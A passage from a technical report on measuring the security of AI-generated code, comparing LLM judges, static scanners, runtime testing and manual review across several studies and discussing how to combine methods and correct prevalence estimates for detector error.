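The scanner's precision was therefore 91% for finding real faults and 11% for finding vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". VulnCheck had questioned the 94.2% because curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 reports in an interim count, but most of the rejected reports described real bugs.

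Curl is probably a harsh test. The project has recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, and the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low. People and other tools have also searched curl intensively, so few serious flaws may remain. Generated code is likely to contain more vulnerabilities, which would raise a scanner's precision. So neither the 94.2% nor the 11% can serve as an error rate for a benchmark of generated code.

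### An empty list is not a certificate

A working exploit can confirm a flaw that a language model reports, but no comparable test can confirm a report that a program is secure, because neither failed attacks nor a model checker's proof can rule out every flaw.

Recent events at curl show that an empty list of findings proves little. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's model Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE then ran its own AI system on the code, and that by the next day Stenberg had counted 29 reports from it. Six led to entries in the public register of known vulnerabilities. In November, Anthropic's own scanning service found the five flaws in the table above.

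Fort works for AISLE and has an interest in the comparison, but Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, independently credits the company's engineers and tools with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else has found in curl. Some of the November flaws may be in new code, since the project changes daily, but new code is unlikely to explain six flaws found within days of the empty lists.

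For a benchmark, the useful question is how often a program that the judge passes is still vulnerable. With prevalence $P$, recall $R$ and specificity $S$, the share is

$$\frac{P(1-R)}{P(1-R) + (1-P)S}$$

On the undisputed RiskyPy programs, GPT-5.1 had a recall of $R$ = 0.78 and a specificity of $S$ = 0.93. At these rates, about 14% of the programs it passes are vulnerable if 40% of all programs are, and about 3% if only 10% are. Both percentages are probably too low, because the recall counts only programs that both engineers recognised as insecure. If the engineers and GPT-5.1 all missed a flaw, the model's "secure" verdict counted as correct.

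A language model judge can be accurate enough to estimate how many programs in a large batch are vulnerable, if its error rates on similar code have been measured against human labels. That accuracy isn't enough to justify deploying a particular program just because the judge passed it.

### When one model family writes and judges the code

A judge may overlook the same vulnerabilities as the model that wrote the code. Suppose a model writes 40 vulnerable versions of the file endpoint, and 20 of them lack the ownership check because the model treated uploads as public. A judge that misses 20% of vulnerable programs from other models would pass about 8 of the 40. If the judge also treats uploads as public, it would pass all 20 of those versions and about 4 of the rest, or about 24 in total.

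One of the two figures that suggest such an effect in Mou and colleagues' study seems to be mislabelled. They report that GPT-4o had a recall of 99.6% on programs by Codex, an older OpenAI model, and 63.1% on programs it had written itself. VC-Judge labelled 88 of GPT-4o's 324 programs vulnerable and 236 secure. No whole number out of 88 gives 63.14%, but 149 out of 236 does. The figures for the other 19 models also fit the number of secure programs, not the number of vulnerable ones.

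The published figure is thus probably GPT-4o's specificity. If so, its accuracy of 67.0% implies that GPT-4o flagged 68 of the 88 vulnerable programs it had written (77%) and 87 of the 236 secure ones (37%). On the Codex programs it had flagged almost everything, secure or not. GPT-4o was therefore better at telling secure programs from vulnerable ones when it had written them, whereas a blind spot would have made it worse. But the two sets also differ in their tasks and in who labelled them, so the comparison doesn't rule out a blind spot.

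Lunghi and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiment by using an OpenAI model to judge code from Qwen and DeepSeek models. They also tested Self-Refine, a general method where a model criticises its own program and rewrites it until it finds no more issues. On SecEvalPlus and BaxBench, which measure security with tests and exploits, Self-Refine changed the share of programs that were both secure and functional by no more than 1.2 percentage points for any of the three models.

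The amount of text the models wrote suggests two different reasons. With Self-Refine, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B produced only about 10% more text on SecEvalPlus than without it, so it must usually have accepted its first draft, even though 87% of its working programs there had failed a security test. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote 15 times as much text as before, so it kept finding things to change, but its secure-and-functional rate went from 31.4% to 31.2%.

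These results are consistent with a shared blind spot but don't prove one. Self-Refine isn't a dedicated security review, and a model may detect a flaw but fail to repair it. A critic from another model family might have done no better. The one large gain from Self-Refine, 11 points for DeepSeek on RiskyPy, came on the benchmark where a model judged whether code was secure. DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 may check for the same familiar patterns, or RiskyPy's flaws may be easier for a model to detect.

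A direct test would have two models from different families write programs for the same tasks and then judge all of them, with exploits as the reference standard. If each model missed more of the flaws in its own programs than the other model did, the models would have family-specific blind spots. Until then, choosing a judge from a different family is a simple precaution, although models trained on much of the same public code may still make some of the same mistakes.

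## What does each method find when all three examine the same programs?

Few studies have applied static scanning, runtime testing and manual review to the same generated programs. Khan did so in a master's thesis completed at the University of Turku in February 2026. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote five versions of five web back ends in Python with the FastAPI framework, 75 programs in all. The back ends were a login system, a document store with three user roles, a file upload service, payments for a web shop, and a webhook handler, which receives automatic notices from another company's server. The prompts described what each program should do and gave no security advice.

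Khan ran Bandit, Semgrep and Schemathesis on all 75 programs, then audited and attacked 30 of them by hand.

### What the automated tools reported

Bandit and Semgrep raised alerts on 61 of the 75 programs. Khan checked every alert and rejected 34% as false, which left 107 findings. Of these, 44 were about passwords and keys, nearly all written directly into the code. Another 33 were about programs that listen on all network addresses, 17 about settings that let other websites call the back end, and 13 about poor error handling.

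The 33 findings about the listen address are doubtful because the programs ran in containers and needed this setting, as in BaxBench. Khan dismissed some of these alerts for that reason but kept the rest. Excluding the 33 findings leaves 74.

Schemathesis produced 161 findings, which the published totals allow us to sort by the program's response:

- 70 were internal errors (status 500), such as a payment program that failed when the amount was too large for its database.
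- 45 leaked information, for example by replying that an email address was already registered.
- 34 were refusals of requests that the program should have accepted according to its own interface description.
- 12 were "service unavailable" errors.

Some of the refusals may be signs of good security. For example, if an interface description specifies only that an endpoint accepts a file, but the program accepts only images and PDFs, Schemathesis would report the file-type check as a fault. The "service unavailable" errors may come from the test environment, which supplied the database address in a form that some of the programs' database libraries couldn't use.

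Schemathesis also tested most programs without logging in. It obtained a valid login for only 13 programs, all from the login task. Khan explains that only an administrator could create users in the document store, and the scanner had no administrator account. It therefore never reached the functions the three roles were meant to protect.

| Task | Static findings (15 programs) | Runtime findings (15 programs) | Manual findings (6 programs) |
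|---|---|---|---|
| Login system | 12 | 47 | 11 |
| Document store with roles | 52 | 16 | 14 |
| File upload | 21 | 29 | 7 |
| Payments | 11 | 41 | 7 |
| Webhooks | 11 | 28 | 6 |
| Total | 107 | 161 | 45 |

The document store had the most static and manual findings and the fewest runtime findings. Its static total is high because the models wrote administrator passwords into the start-up code, and its runtime total is low at least partly because the scanner was locked out. Someone who had only the runtime results might conclude that the models handled access control best.

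### What manual work found

For each task, Khan added up each program's confirmed static and runtime findings and picked the three programs with the lowest totals and the three with the highest. Khan reviewed these 30 programs manually, auditing the code against selected requirements from ASVS, the OWASP checklist, and running penetration tests. The tests used attacks from a prepared notebook, such as forging a login token or requesting another user's record.

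Khan's manual review found 45 flaws in 22 of the 30 programs, and Khan rated 21 of the flaws as high severity. Of the 45, 26 (58%) exposed data to people who shouldn't see it, compared with 28% of the runtime findings. Schemathesis found no program that let an unauthorised request through, but Khan repeatedly found DeepSeek programs that let one user reach another's records, the same kind of flaw as the missing ownership check in `get_file`.

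Three of the flaws show what the tools missed and whether they had to miss it. The code below is shortened.

#### Users who make themselves administrators

In some versions of the document store, the form for creating an account included the user's role:

```python
class UserCreate(BaseModel):
    username: str
    password: str
    role: str

@app.post("/users")
def create_user(data: UserCreate):
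    save_user(data.username, data.password, role=data.role)
```

An attacker registers with the role "admin", and the program stores it. In this flaw, called mass assignment, the program copies everything the user sends into the account, including fields that only the program should set. The program validates the request but accepts "admin" because it is a valid role.

A static rule could catch many such cases by flagging any endpoint that accepts a field called `role` or `is_admin` without a login check. It would miss a privileged field with an unusual name, and it would have to follow inheritance to catch DeepSeek's version, which took the `role` field from a shared parent class. An exploit test that registers as an administrator and then tries to delete a document would be more reliable. But Khan's prompts let the models choose the addresses and field names, so somebody would have to adapt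 the test to each program.

Whether this code is vulnerable depends on who can call the endpoint. If only administrators can create accounts, the form needs a role field so that they can assign roles. Khan says that all three models let only administrators create accounts, but also that any user could register as an administrator in some of the same programs. These claims can't both be true of the same program. The published DeepSeek code shows no login check on the endpoint, so the flaw appears to be real there, and Schemathesis could in principle have created its own account.

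#### A large request that arrives before the login check

One GPT-5.2 version of the document store checked the user's key on every upload, yet a stranger could still crash it:

```python
@app.post("/documents")
def create_document(
    doc: DocumentCreate,
    user: User = Depends(get_current_user),
):
    return save_document(doc, user)
```

Khan sent a 500 MB request without a valid key. The program read all of it into memory and ran out of memory before it reached the login check.

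Swapping the two parameters would not help, because FastAPI reads the whole body of such a request before it runs a login check of this kind. A maximum length for the document's text would not help either, because FastAPI applies it only once the body is in memory. The usual defence is to limit the size of the body before the request reaches the application. The web server nginx, for example, rejects bodies over 1 MB by default, so the same program could be safe behind nginx but vulnerable when exposed directly, as it was in Khan's test.

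A static rule could report every FastAPI program that sets no size limit, but it would flag most FastAPI programs and couldn't detect a limit enforced by something in front of the program, such as a proxy. A runtime test would work better. It would send a large request body without logging in and check whether the server rejects it early. The same test would work on almost any program that accepts data. Schemathesis missed the flaw only because it didn't send a request that large.

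#### Paying twice for one order

A GPT-5.2 payment program tried to prevent double payments by checking the order's status first:

```python
order = db.get(Order, order_id)
if order.status == "paid":
    raise HTTPException(409)
charge(order)
order.status = "paid"
db.commit()
```

If two payment requests arrive together, both can read the status before either changes it, and the program charges the customer twice. Khan triggered this by sending simultaneous requests. Locking the order's database row during the check would make the second request wait for the first to finish. A Gemini webhook handler had the same fault and recorded one event several times.

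A static rule could look for code that reads a value, tests it and then changes it without a lock. It would raise false alarms wherever the database itself forbids duplicates, because that protection is defined in a separate schema file. A runtime test can send simultaneous payments and count the charges, although it may need many attempts, as with the storage limit discussed earlier.

A scripted test could therefore have caught all three flaws, and Khan's notebook of attacks is in effect a set of such tests. The manual work added a person who thought of the attacks. Bandit, Semgrep and Schemathesis missed these flaws as Khan ran them, so only the manual work found them, but this doesn't show that automated methods can't.

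The scanners also missed a server-side request forgery flaw in a DeepSeek webhook handler, which sent requests to any address the user supplied, including addresses inside the server's own network. Semgrep's rule for addresses computed at run time targets this pattern, so the miss in Khan's study probably reflects the choice or coverage of rules.

Manual work also has gaps. For the file upload task, the listed attacks included disguised file types, malicious scripts and very large files, but none used a second account, so Khan could have found a missing ownership check only by reading the code. Three Gemini upload services received the verdict "secure", which depends on Khan not having missed such a flaw.

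### Did the automated scores predict the manual verdicts?

Khan lists the automated findings and the manual verdict for each of the 30 audited programs, so we can compare them. Khan had already removed false alarms from the static findings.

| | Vulnerable by hand | Secure by hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one static finding | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| No static finding | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 22 | 8 | 30 |

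Static findings were somewhat informative, since 88% of the programs that had one were vulnerable, compared with 73% of all 30 programs. Runtime findings were hardly informative, since 76% of the programs that had one (19 of 25) were vulnerable.

Even the static result overstates how well static scanning did, because the scan and the audit can flag the same program for different flaws, as on BaxBench. One DeepSeek document store had eight static findings, but none covered the flaw that let users make themselves administrators. In other cases the two methods may have found the same flaw, since the audit checklist also covered hard-coded secrets and the listen address.

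The combined score failed most clearly on the document store. Manual review found eight flaws in the three programs with the best scores, all by GPT-5.2, and six in the three with the worst scores. The three best-scoring programs had no static findings and only two runtime findings each. They included two programs with the role flaw and the one that crashed on a large request.

Only two of the 30 programs in the list had no static or runtime findings, and Khan judged both secure. The list therefore doesn't support Khan's statement that several programs with no automated findings failed under manual attack.

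### How far the figures reach

The 73% covers only the 30 programs Khan chose for having the best and worst automated scores, so it can't be taken as the rate for all 75. Of the 15 best-scored programs, 9 were vulnerable (60%), as were 13 of the 15 worst-scored (87%). If the rate for the 45 programs with scores in between fell between these two, the overall rate would be about 65% to 81%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 29% to 89%.

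The selection also makes it hard to compare the models. GPT-5.2 wrote the three best-scored payment programs and DeepSeek wrote the three worst-scored. Khan credits Gemini with a clean record on payments, but the manual sample included none of its payment programs.

One person made all the manual judgements, and some of the standards were strict. The attacks on the login task included flooding the login page with attempts and measuring whether reply times reveal which accounts exist. The prompt didn't ask for protection against either attack, which may help explain why all six audited login systems failed. Khan also lists DeepSeek's use of floating-point numbers for prices as a flaw, but this causes tiny rounding errors, and many reviewers would call it a bug rather than a security flaw.

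### A second study of generated applications

Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, applied a similar set of methods to twelve web applications written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The model wrote six applications twice, once from a plain prompt and once from the same prompt with a list of security requirements. Andročec scanned the code statically with Bandit, Semgrep and ESLint (a JavaScript checker), and tested the running applications with ZAP and Nikto (a web server scanner). He then attacked each application by hand, for example by changing prices in an order or forging login tokens.

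The tools and manual tests produced 85 candidate findings after Andročec merged duplicates, and 75 of them were confirmed. Manual checks helped to remove false alarms as well as find flaws. ZAP reported an SQL injection, but Andročec couldn't exploit it with a specialised tool, and the source code showed that the query was safe. Nikto reported an exposed WordPress configuration file on an application that didn't use WordPress's programming language.

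As in Khan's study, most confirmed findings (48 of 75) were configuration problems. Up to 24 of these did not come from the model, because Andročec supplied the container settings that run each application with full administrator rights and expose it on all addresses, and counted both as weaknesses. Only manual testing found the most severe flaw.

The plain prompts led to 51 confirmed findings, including all 13 rated high or critical, and the security prompts led to 24. The sample is small, with one run per prompt, and only one person judged severity, but the results suggest that the mix of flaws each method can find depends on the prompt. Once the severe flaws are gone, most of the remaining findings are low-severity configuration issues that scanners readily report.

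### The same comparison on human-written software

Researchers made this comparison on human-written software long before language models could write applications. Austin's 2011 thesis, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, tested two web applications for patient records, OpenEMR (in PHP) and Tolven (in Java). The thesis includes work published that year with Laurie Williams. Elder and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 on the much larger OpenMRS.

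| Method | OpenEMR (2011) | Tolven (2011) | OpenMRS (2022) | More severe flaws in OpenMRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | 1,321 (32.4 per hour) | 50 (2.8 per hour) | 823 (1.2 per hour) | 142 |
| Runtime scanner | 710 (71 per hour) | 22 (22 per hour) | 23 (0.6 per hour) | 17 |
| Systematic manual test | 63 (0.6 per hour) | 36 (0.9 per hour) | 37 (0.7 per hour) | 32 |
| Exploratory manual test | 12 (0.4 per hour) | 0 | 185 (2.2 per hour) | 165 |

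The static scanners found the most flaws in all three systems. In OpenMRS, however, only 17% of their findings were among the more severe flaws, compared with 89% of the findings from exploratory testing. The total for exploratory testing is high partly because 62 students found about three flaws each.

Measured by flaws found per hour, the runtime scanner was by far the fastest method in the 2011 study, and exploratory testing was in the 2022 study. Differences in counting explain much of this reversal. In OpenEMR, 984 of the static scanner's 1,321 findings were SQL injections that passed through one in-house function with poor input checks. Austin counted every call to that function. Counting them all as one flaw would reduce the static scanner's rate from about 32 to 8 per hour. Elder and colleagues instead merged alerts with a common cause, and their runtime scanners produced about 34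 correct alerts for every flaw counted.

The rates also depended on who did the work. Those for OpenMRS come from students who each covered part of the system. When the researchers reviewed the static alerts, they confirmed an estimated 18 to 32 flaws per hour, similar to the 2011 rate for OpenEMR and far above the students' rate for any method. The finding that manual testing was at least as fast as the tools therefore applies to the students. According to the follow-up study *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013), the 2011 rates also leave out set-up time, and this omission favours automated tools.

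False alarm rates also varied widely. The static scanner was wrong on 98% of its security alerts in Tolven and 74% in OpenEMR, while the two static scanners used on OpenMRS were wrong on only about 2% of their alerts combined. One of the two runtime scanners on OpenMRS was wrong on 91% of its alerts, mainly because none of its 2,537 path traversal alerts was correct.

### How little do the methods overlap?

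All of these studies report that different methods find different flaws. Austin found almost no flaws with more than one method, and the 2013 study, which added a third health record system, called the results "largely orthogonal". Static scanners found 823 flaws in OpenMRS, and other methods found only one of these, an error page that revealed details of the system.

The methods that test the running program overlapped much more with each other than with source code scanning. Systematic manual testing found 37 flaws in OpenMRS, 26 of which another method also found.

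Part of that divide comes from how the researchers counted flaws. OpenMRS lacked protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. The static scanners reported 233 functions that didn't sufficiently restrict incoming requests, while a runtime scanner reported the missing protection once, for the whole application. Elder and colleagues describe these as similar problems but count them as separate flaws, so these findings don't add to the overlap. Andročec's method, which merges all findings of the same type in an application, would be more likely to show a match.

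Khan also concludes that the three methods found largely different flaws. The thesis compares totals, types and examples but does not match individual flaws across methods, so its evidence that the findings overlap little is weaker than the OpenMRS evidence, even though the types of flaw clearly differ.

In the older studies, SQL injection made up three quarters of the confirmed static findings in OpenEMR, but it accounted for none of Khan's 107. Khan's scanners did flag database queries, but the alerts Khan describes were false alarms on safe code. Injection of any kind accounted for only 4 of Andročec's 75 findings. The models may not be the only reason, since modern libraries make safe queries easy to write and the generated programs were small. Still, if current models rarely make this mistake, static scans of their code will rarely find the type of flaw that scanners once found most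 often.

The table below lists the types of flaw for which these studies report results by method. "None" means the method reported no such flaw with the tools and settings used. "Injection" includes cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. The studies differ in how they count flaws and in how much effort went into each method, so the numbers show which types of flaw a method found but don't measure how good the method is.

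| Type of flaw | Static scanner | Runtime scanner | Manual work | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded passwords and keys | 42 | None | Covered by the code audit | Khan |
| Errors on unexpected input | 13 alerts about error handling | 70 internal errors | Crashes from oversized requests | Khan |
| Users who exceed their permissions | None | None | Found in several programs | Khan |
| Server-side request forgery | None | None | Found in a DeepSeek program | Khan |
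| Simultaneous requests processed twice | None | None | Found in GPT-5.2 and Gemini programs | Khan |
| Injection in OpenEMR | 1,155 | 221 | 8 exploratory, 16 systematic | Austin, as sorted by Elder and colleagues |
| Injection in OpenMRS | 58 | 11 | 119 exploratory, 5 systematic | Elder and colleagues |
| Login and identity flaws in OpenMRS | 2 | 1 | 10 exploratory, 13 systematic | Elder and colleagues |
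| Logging and monitoring flaws in OpenMRS | None | None | 9 exploratory, 3 systematic | Elder and colleagues |
| Insecure configuration in OpenMRS | 15 | 6 | 4 exploratory, 5 systematic | Elder and colleagues |

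## How can the three methods be combined?

A team can run several methods on every program and merge the results, or use one method to select programs for the next. Merging results usually means fewer missed vulnerabilities but more false alarms. Running methods in sequence saves money, but the final result depends on which programs the first method passes on.

### Flag if any method flags, or only if all do

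Counting a program as vulnerable when any method flags it misses fewer vulnerable programs but raises more false alarms. Requiring every method to flag it has the opposite effect. The table applies both rules to Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 programs, using the outcome tables rebuilt earlier.

| Rule | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Recall + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
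| Semgrep alone | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Either scanner flags | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Both scanners flag | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The recall for "either" is 0.34 + 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.58. Subtracting 0.30, the recall for "both (agreement)", avoids double-counting the programs that both scanners caught. This assumes that Firouzi and Ghafari use "both (agreement)" to mean programs that both scanners flagged.

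The last column is 0 for a flag that carries no information and 1 for a perfect flag. Its values hardly change, so neither rule makes the scanners much more informative. For any two methods, the "either" and "both" values have the same sum as the two methods' separate values, so any gain from one rule comes with an equal loss from the other.

If the two scanners' misses were independent, at least one of them would have caught about 70% of the vulnerable programs instead of 58%.

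The "any" rule is a poor way to include human reviewers, because they can't overrule a scanner's false alarm. Counting every program that the reviewers or either scanner flagged would class 61% of the 1,080 programs as vulnerable, although the reviewers flagged only 39%.

### A scanner and a model reviewer together

Combining methods helps more when they miss different flaws. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 open-source web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. The scanner Snyk Code found 89, and Claude Code's built-in security review, running the model Opus 5, found 85. Together they found 101. Five other set-ups based on language models found none beyond those 101.

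The scanner found 16 vulnerabilities that the model missed, including six open redirects. The model found 12 that the scanner missed. Seven of these spanned several files, and one let a user reach another user's records, as the missing ownership check in `get_file` does.

Detecting the extra vulnerabilities meant checking more findings. The two tools reported 539, 425 of them from the scanner. Many of the scanner's findings were of types the benchmark didn't score, such as hard-coded passwords, and some of these may be real vulnerabilities. Counting only the scored types leaves 234 findings to check.

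The scanner caught vulnerabilities that the review missed partly because the instructions in Claude Code's review command exclude one type of flaw and require very high confidence before reporting open redirects and one other type. When Tal and colleagues replaced the command with their own prompt on 19 of the applications, Opus 5 found 93 of 105 vulnerabilities, and the scanner added only five more.

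Giving the scanner's findings to the model did not have the same effect as merging the two lists. At medium effort, Opus 5 found 80 vulnerabilities when it had to run Snyk Code during its review and 81 when it worked alone. A team that wants everything either tool finds should therefore keep the scanner's alerts rather than rely on the model to repeat them.

All the researchers work for Snyk, which sells the scanner. They also used OpenAI and Anthropic models to help plant some of the flaws, which may have made those flaws easier for similar models to find. They ran each model set-up only once per application.

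### Cheap checks first

Snyk Code scanned the 20 applications in 8 minutes, while the comparable model reviews took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours. This difference is the main reason to run the methods in sequence. A team can run the scanner first, then use the slower method either on flagged programs to remove false alarms or on unflagged programs to find some of what the scanner missed.

Reviewing only the programs a scanner flags won't find vulnerabilities the scanner missed. If a perfect reviewer checked every program that Semgrep flagged in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, precision would rise from 52% to 100%, but recall would stay at 54%. A second check that rejects some correct alerts would lower recall. The exploit generator in *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) produced valid attacks for about 70% of exploitable findings. If it did equally well on Semgrep's correct alerts and a team dropped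 every alert without an exploit, recall would fall to about 38% (0.54 × 0.70).

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on agent skills, packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an AI agent can do. A language model gave the final verdict on any skill flagged by either a pattern scanner or a set of text classifiers. On 200 skills that experts had labelled, the pattern scanner alone had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 91.2%. After the model's check, precision was 86.7% and recall was 82.5%. The check removed about 15 of 23 false alarms, but five or six more vulnerable skills were missed.

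Liu and colleagues required more confidence to dismiss a scanner alert (0.8) than to confirm one (0.6). According to their paper, the higher threshold reduced by 23% the number of vulnerable skills that the model wrongly cleared.

Pourleyli and colleagues used the opposite sequence, in which only files without alerts went on to the model.

| Stage | Input | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit and Semgrep scan the code | 1,355 files | 77 seconds | None |
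| A model lists suspected weaknesses | 654 files | 10.5 hours | 24.6 million |
| The model writes and runs exploits | 394 suspected weaknesses | 18.2 hours | 71.7 million |

The two model stages used about 800,000 tokens and 14 minutes for each of the 120 weaknesses they confirmed. Pourleyli and colleagues therefore recommend exploit verification for selected programs only. Stopping the five exploit runs as soon as three agreed would give the same yes-or-no verdict with up to 40% fewer runs.

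### Running the program to check an alert

A static alert gives a runtime test a place to aim, but it doesn't supply a working attack. Suppose a version of the file endpoint has this code:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
if request.args.get("mode") == "download":
    return send_file(os.path.join("/srv/uploads", name))
```

The scanner reports that `name` can reach `send_file`. A test that requests `../../etc/passwd` without setting `mode=download` never reaches that line, so the alert would wrongly look like a false alarm. The system in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) gives the alert to an agent, which works out the conditions along the path, builds an input that meets them and runs it.

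Directed fuzzing does a similar job without a language model, by favouring inputs that bring the program closer to the flagged line. *Multiple Targets Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2022) aimed its fuzzer, LeoFuzz, at unfiltered alerts that a static analyser raised in Libming, a C library. LeoFuzz triggered known vulnerabilities faster than the four tools in the comparison.

Fuzzing every warning often takes too much computation. *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs* (2026) trains a system to select which warnings to fuzz. The system learns whether static or runtime checks work better for each class of warning. For instance, fuzzing is less effective at finding errors that appear only when threads run in a particular order.

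A language model can also filter alerts by reading the code. *ZeroFalse* (2025) applies this approach to CodeQL's alerts for Java and reports fewer false positives and high recall. The test set contained only alerts, so the recall figure doesn't account for vulnerabilities that CodeQL missed.

Correct labels for such tests are hard to get. *SastBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that sort alerts, uses a simple scanner's filtered alerts as its false positives and acknowledges that some may be real vulnerabilities. An agent that correctly confirms one of those would be marked wrong.

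Most of these evaluations used human-written code. An early system for generated code, *AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024), combined three agents. One wrote a Python program, another read it for vulnerabilities, and a third ran it with varied inputs and reported crashes. Bandit flagged 44 of the 121 resulting programs, compared with 59 when GPT-4o worked alone.

That result is weak evidence for or against combining static and runtime checks. The fuzzing agent processed 65 programs and led to fixes in only five, and Bandit can't check whether a crash is gone. Nunez and colleagues also tested functionality on a different set of tasks, so some of the 121 programs may have stopped triggering alerts because they no longer work.

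### Why unflagged programs need review

If experts review mostly programs that the scanner flagged, its recall will look too high, an error known as verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a medical example whose numbers apply equally well to code.

Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 500 programs. Experts review 75 of the flagged programs and find 50 vulnerable, then review 40 of the 400 unflagged programs and find 5 vulnerable. They reviewed three quarters of the flagged programs, so the 50 they found there represent about 67. They reviewed a tenth of the unflagged programs, so the 5 they found there represent about 50. The scanner's recall is therefore about 57% (67 of 117). Counting only the reviewed programs would give 91% (50 of 55), which is too high because the experts reviewed a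 larger share of the flagged programs.

The corrected recall changes a lot with small differences in how many vulnerable programs the experts find. If they had found one among the 40 instead of five, the same calculation would give a recall of 87%, and if they had found none, it would give 100%. The sample of unflagged programs therefore has to be random and large enough to contain more than a handful of vulnerable ones.

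### Correcting a scanner's rate

If a scanner's recall $R$ and specificity $S$ are known, the share of programs it flags, $F$, can be converted into an estimate of the share that are vulnerable, $P$. The flagged share is $F = RP + (1-S)(1-P)$, as explained earlier. Solving for $P$ gives a correction that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$P = \frac{F + S - 1}{R + S - 1}$$

For Semgrep in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, $F$ is 0.40, $S$ is about 0.69 and $R$ is 0.54. The formula gives 0.09 / 0.23, or 39%. This matches the reviewers' figure because $S$ was calculated from that figure, so the example confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the estimate would be right for new programs.

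The corrected rate is also sensitive to small errors in its inputs. Calculating the specificity from Semgrep's published precision gives 0.68 instead of 0.69 because of rounding, and this lowers the estimate to 36%. Dividing by 0.23 also multiplies any error in the flagged share by more than four. With 1,080 independent programs, the flagged share has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, even if recall and specificity are known exactly.

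In practice they come from a reviewed sample and add errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{\frac{F(1-F)}{n} + P^2\frac{R(1-R)}{m_v} + (1-P)^2\frac{S(1-S)}{m_s}}{(R+S-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of scanned programs, and $m_v$ and $m_s$ are the numbers of reviewed programs that turned out to be vulnerable and secure. Suppose a team scans 10,000 programs with Semgrep and reviews a random 400, of which 156 are vulnerable. The corrected rate has a margin of error of about 21 points. If the team ignored the scanner and reported the rate among the 400 reviewed programs, the margin would be about 5 points.

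The correction works better with a more accurate detector. For Liu and colleagues' pipeline, recall and specificity add up to 1.77, so the denominator is 0.77. The correction moved their estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5% of skills. They report a 95% interval of 23.1% to 30.2%, but their formula gives a wider one, 21.5% to 31.4%.

There is a simpler way to use a reviewed sample from the same batch. Let $a$ be the share of reviewed flagged programs that are vulnerable, and $b$ the same share for unflagged programs. Then

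$$P = Fa + (1-F)b$$

This formula does not divide by a small number, and it remains valid if the team deliberately reviews more flagged programs, as long as the team chooses at random within the flagged and unflagged groups. Liu and colleagues say they oversampled flagged skills, which can distort recall measured on the whole sample. In their sample, 52 of the 60 flagged skills and 11 of the 140 unflagged ones were vulnerable. The simpler formula gives 28.4%.

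The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the reviewed sample comes from another batch, because it allows prevalence to differ between batches. But it assumes that recall and specificity stay the same, and they often don't. In Lunghi and colleagues' study, the scanners' recall for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash was 93.8% on RiskyPy and 4.2% on SecEvalPlus. Applying the RiskyPy error rates to the flagged share on SecEvalPlus gives a prevalence below −1,000%, while the security tests found 62.0% of the working programs insecure. That estimate is clearly impossible, but smaller changes in the error rates could produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

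The correction also fails if the detector flags nothing, because the formula can then only return zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges for AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

When vulnerabilities are rare, the estimate depends mostly on specificity. Suppose a scanner with a recall of 80% flags 5% of programs. The corrected prevalence is 2.6% if its specificity is 97%, but 1.3% if it is 96%. For the same problem in content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends reviewing many negative cases and drawing the validation sample the same way as the main one.

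### A plan for 10,000 programs

Suppose a team has $20,000 to find out how often a model's programs are vulnerable. It already has 10,000 programs, each written for a different request, and functional tests for them. The programs average 77 lines. As in the earlier estimates, two expert readings and any discussion cost about $39 per program, and a million tokens cost $10.

1. The team runs the functional tests on all 10,000 programs. Suppose 8,000 work. The other 2,000 count as failures and need no security review.
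2. It scans the 8,000 with Semgrep, which takes a few minutes, and has a model judge read each one, for about $240.
3. It sorts the programs into three groups: those the judge flagged, those only the scanner flagged, and those neither flagged.
4. It draws random samples from the three groups, 450 programs in total.
5. An exploit agent attacks the 450 programs. At the token use Pourleyli and colleagues recorded, this costs about $660. Attacking all 8,000 would cost about $11,800, more than half the budget.
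6. Two experts read each of the 450 programs without seeing the automated verdicts. They then look at the exploit results and agree on a label. This costs $17,550.

The remaining $1,550 pays for computing and a trial review of about 30 programs, in which the experts settle what counts as exploitable.

All 450 programs get the same checks, whether or not anything flagged them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes the method under study look more accurate than it is.

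The results might look like this:

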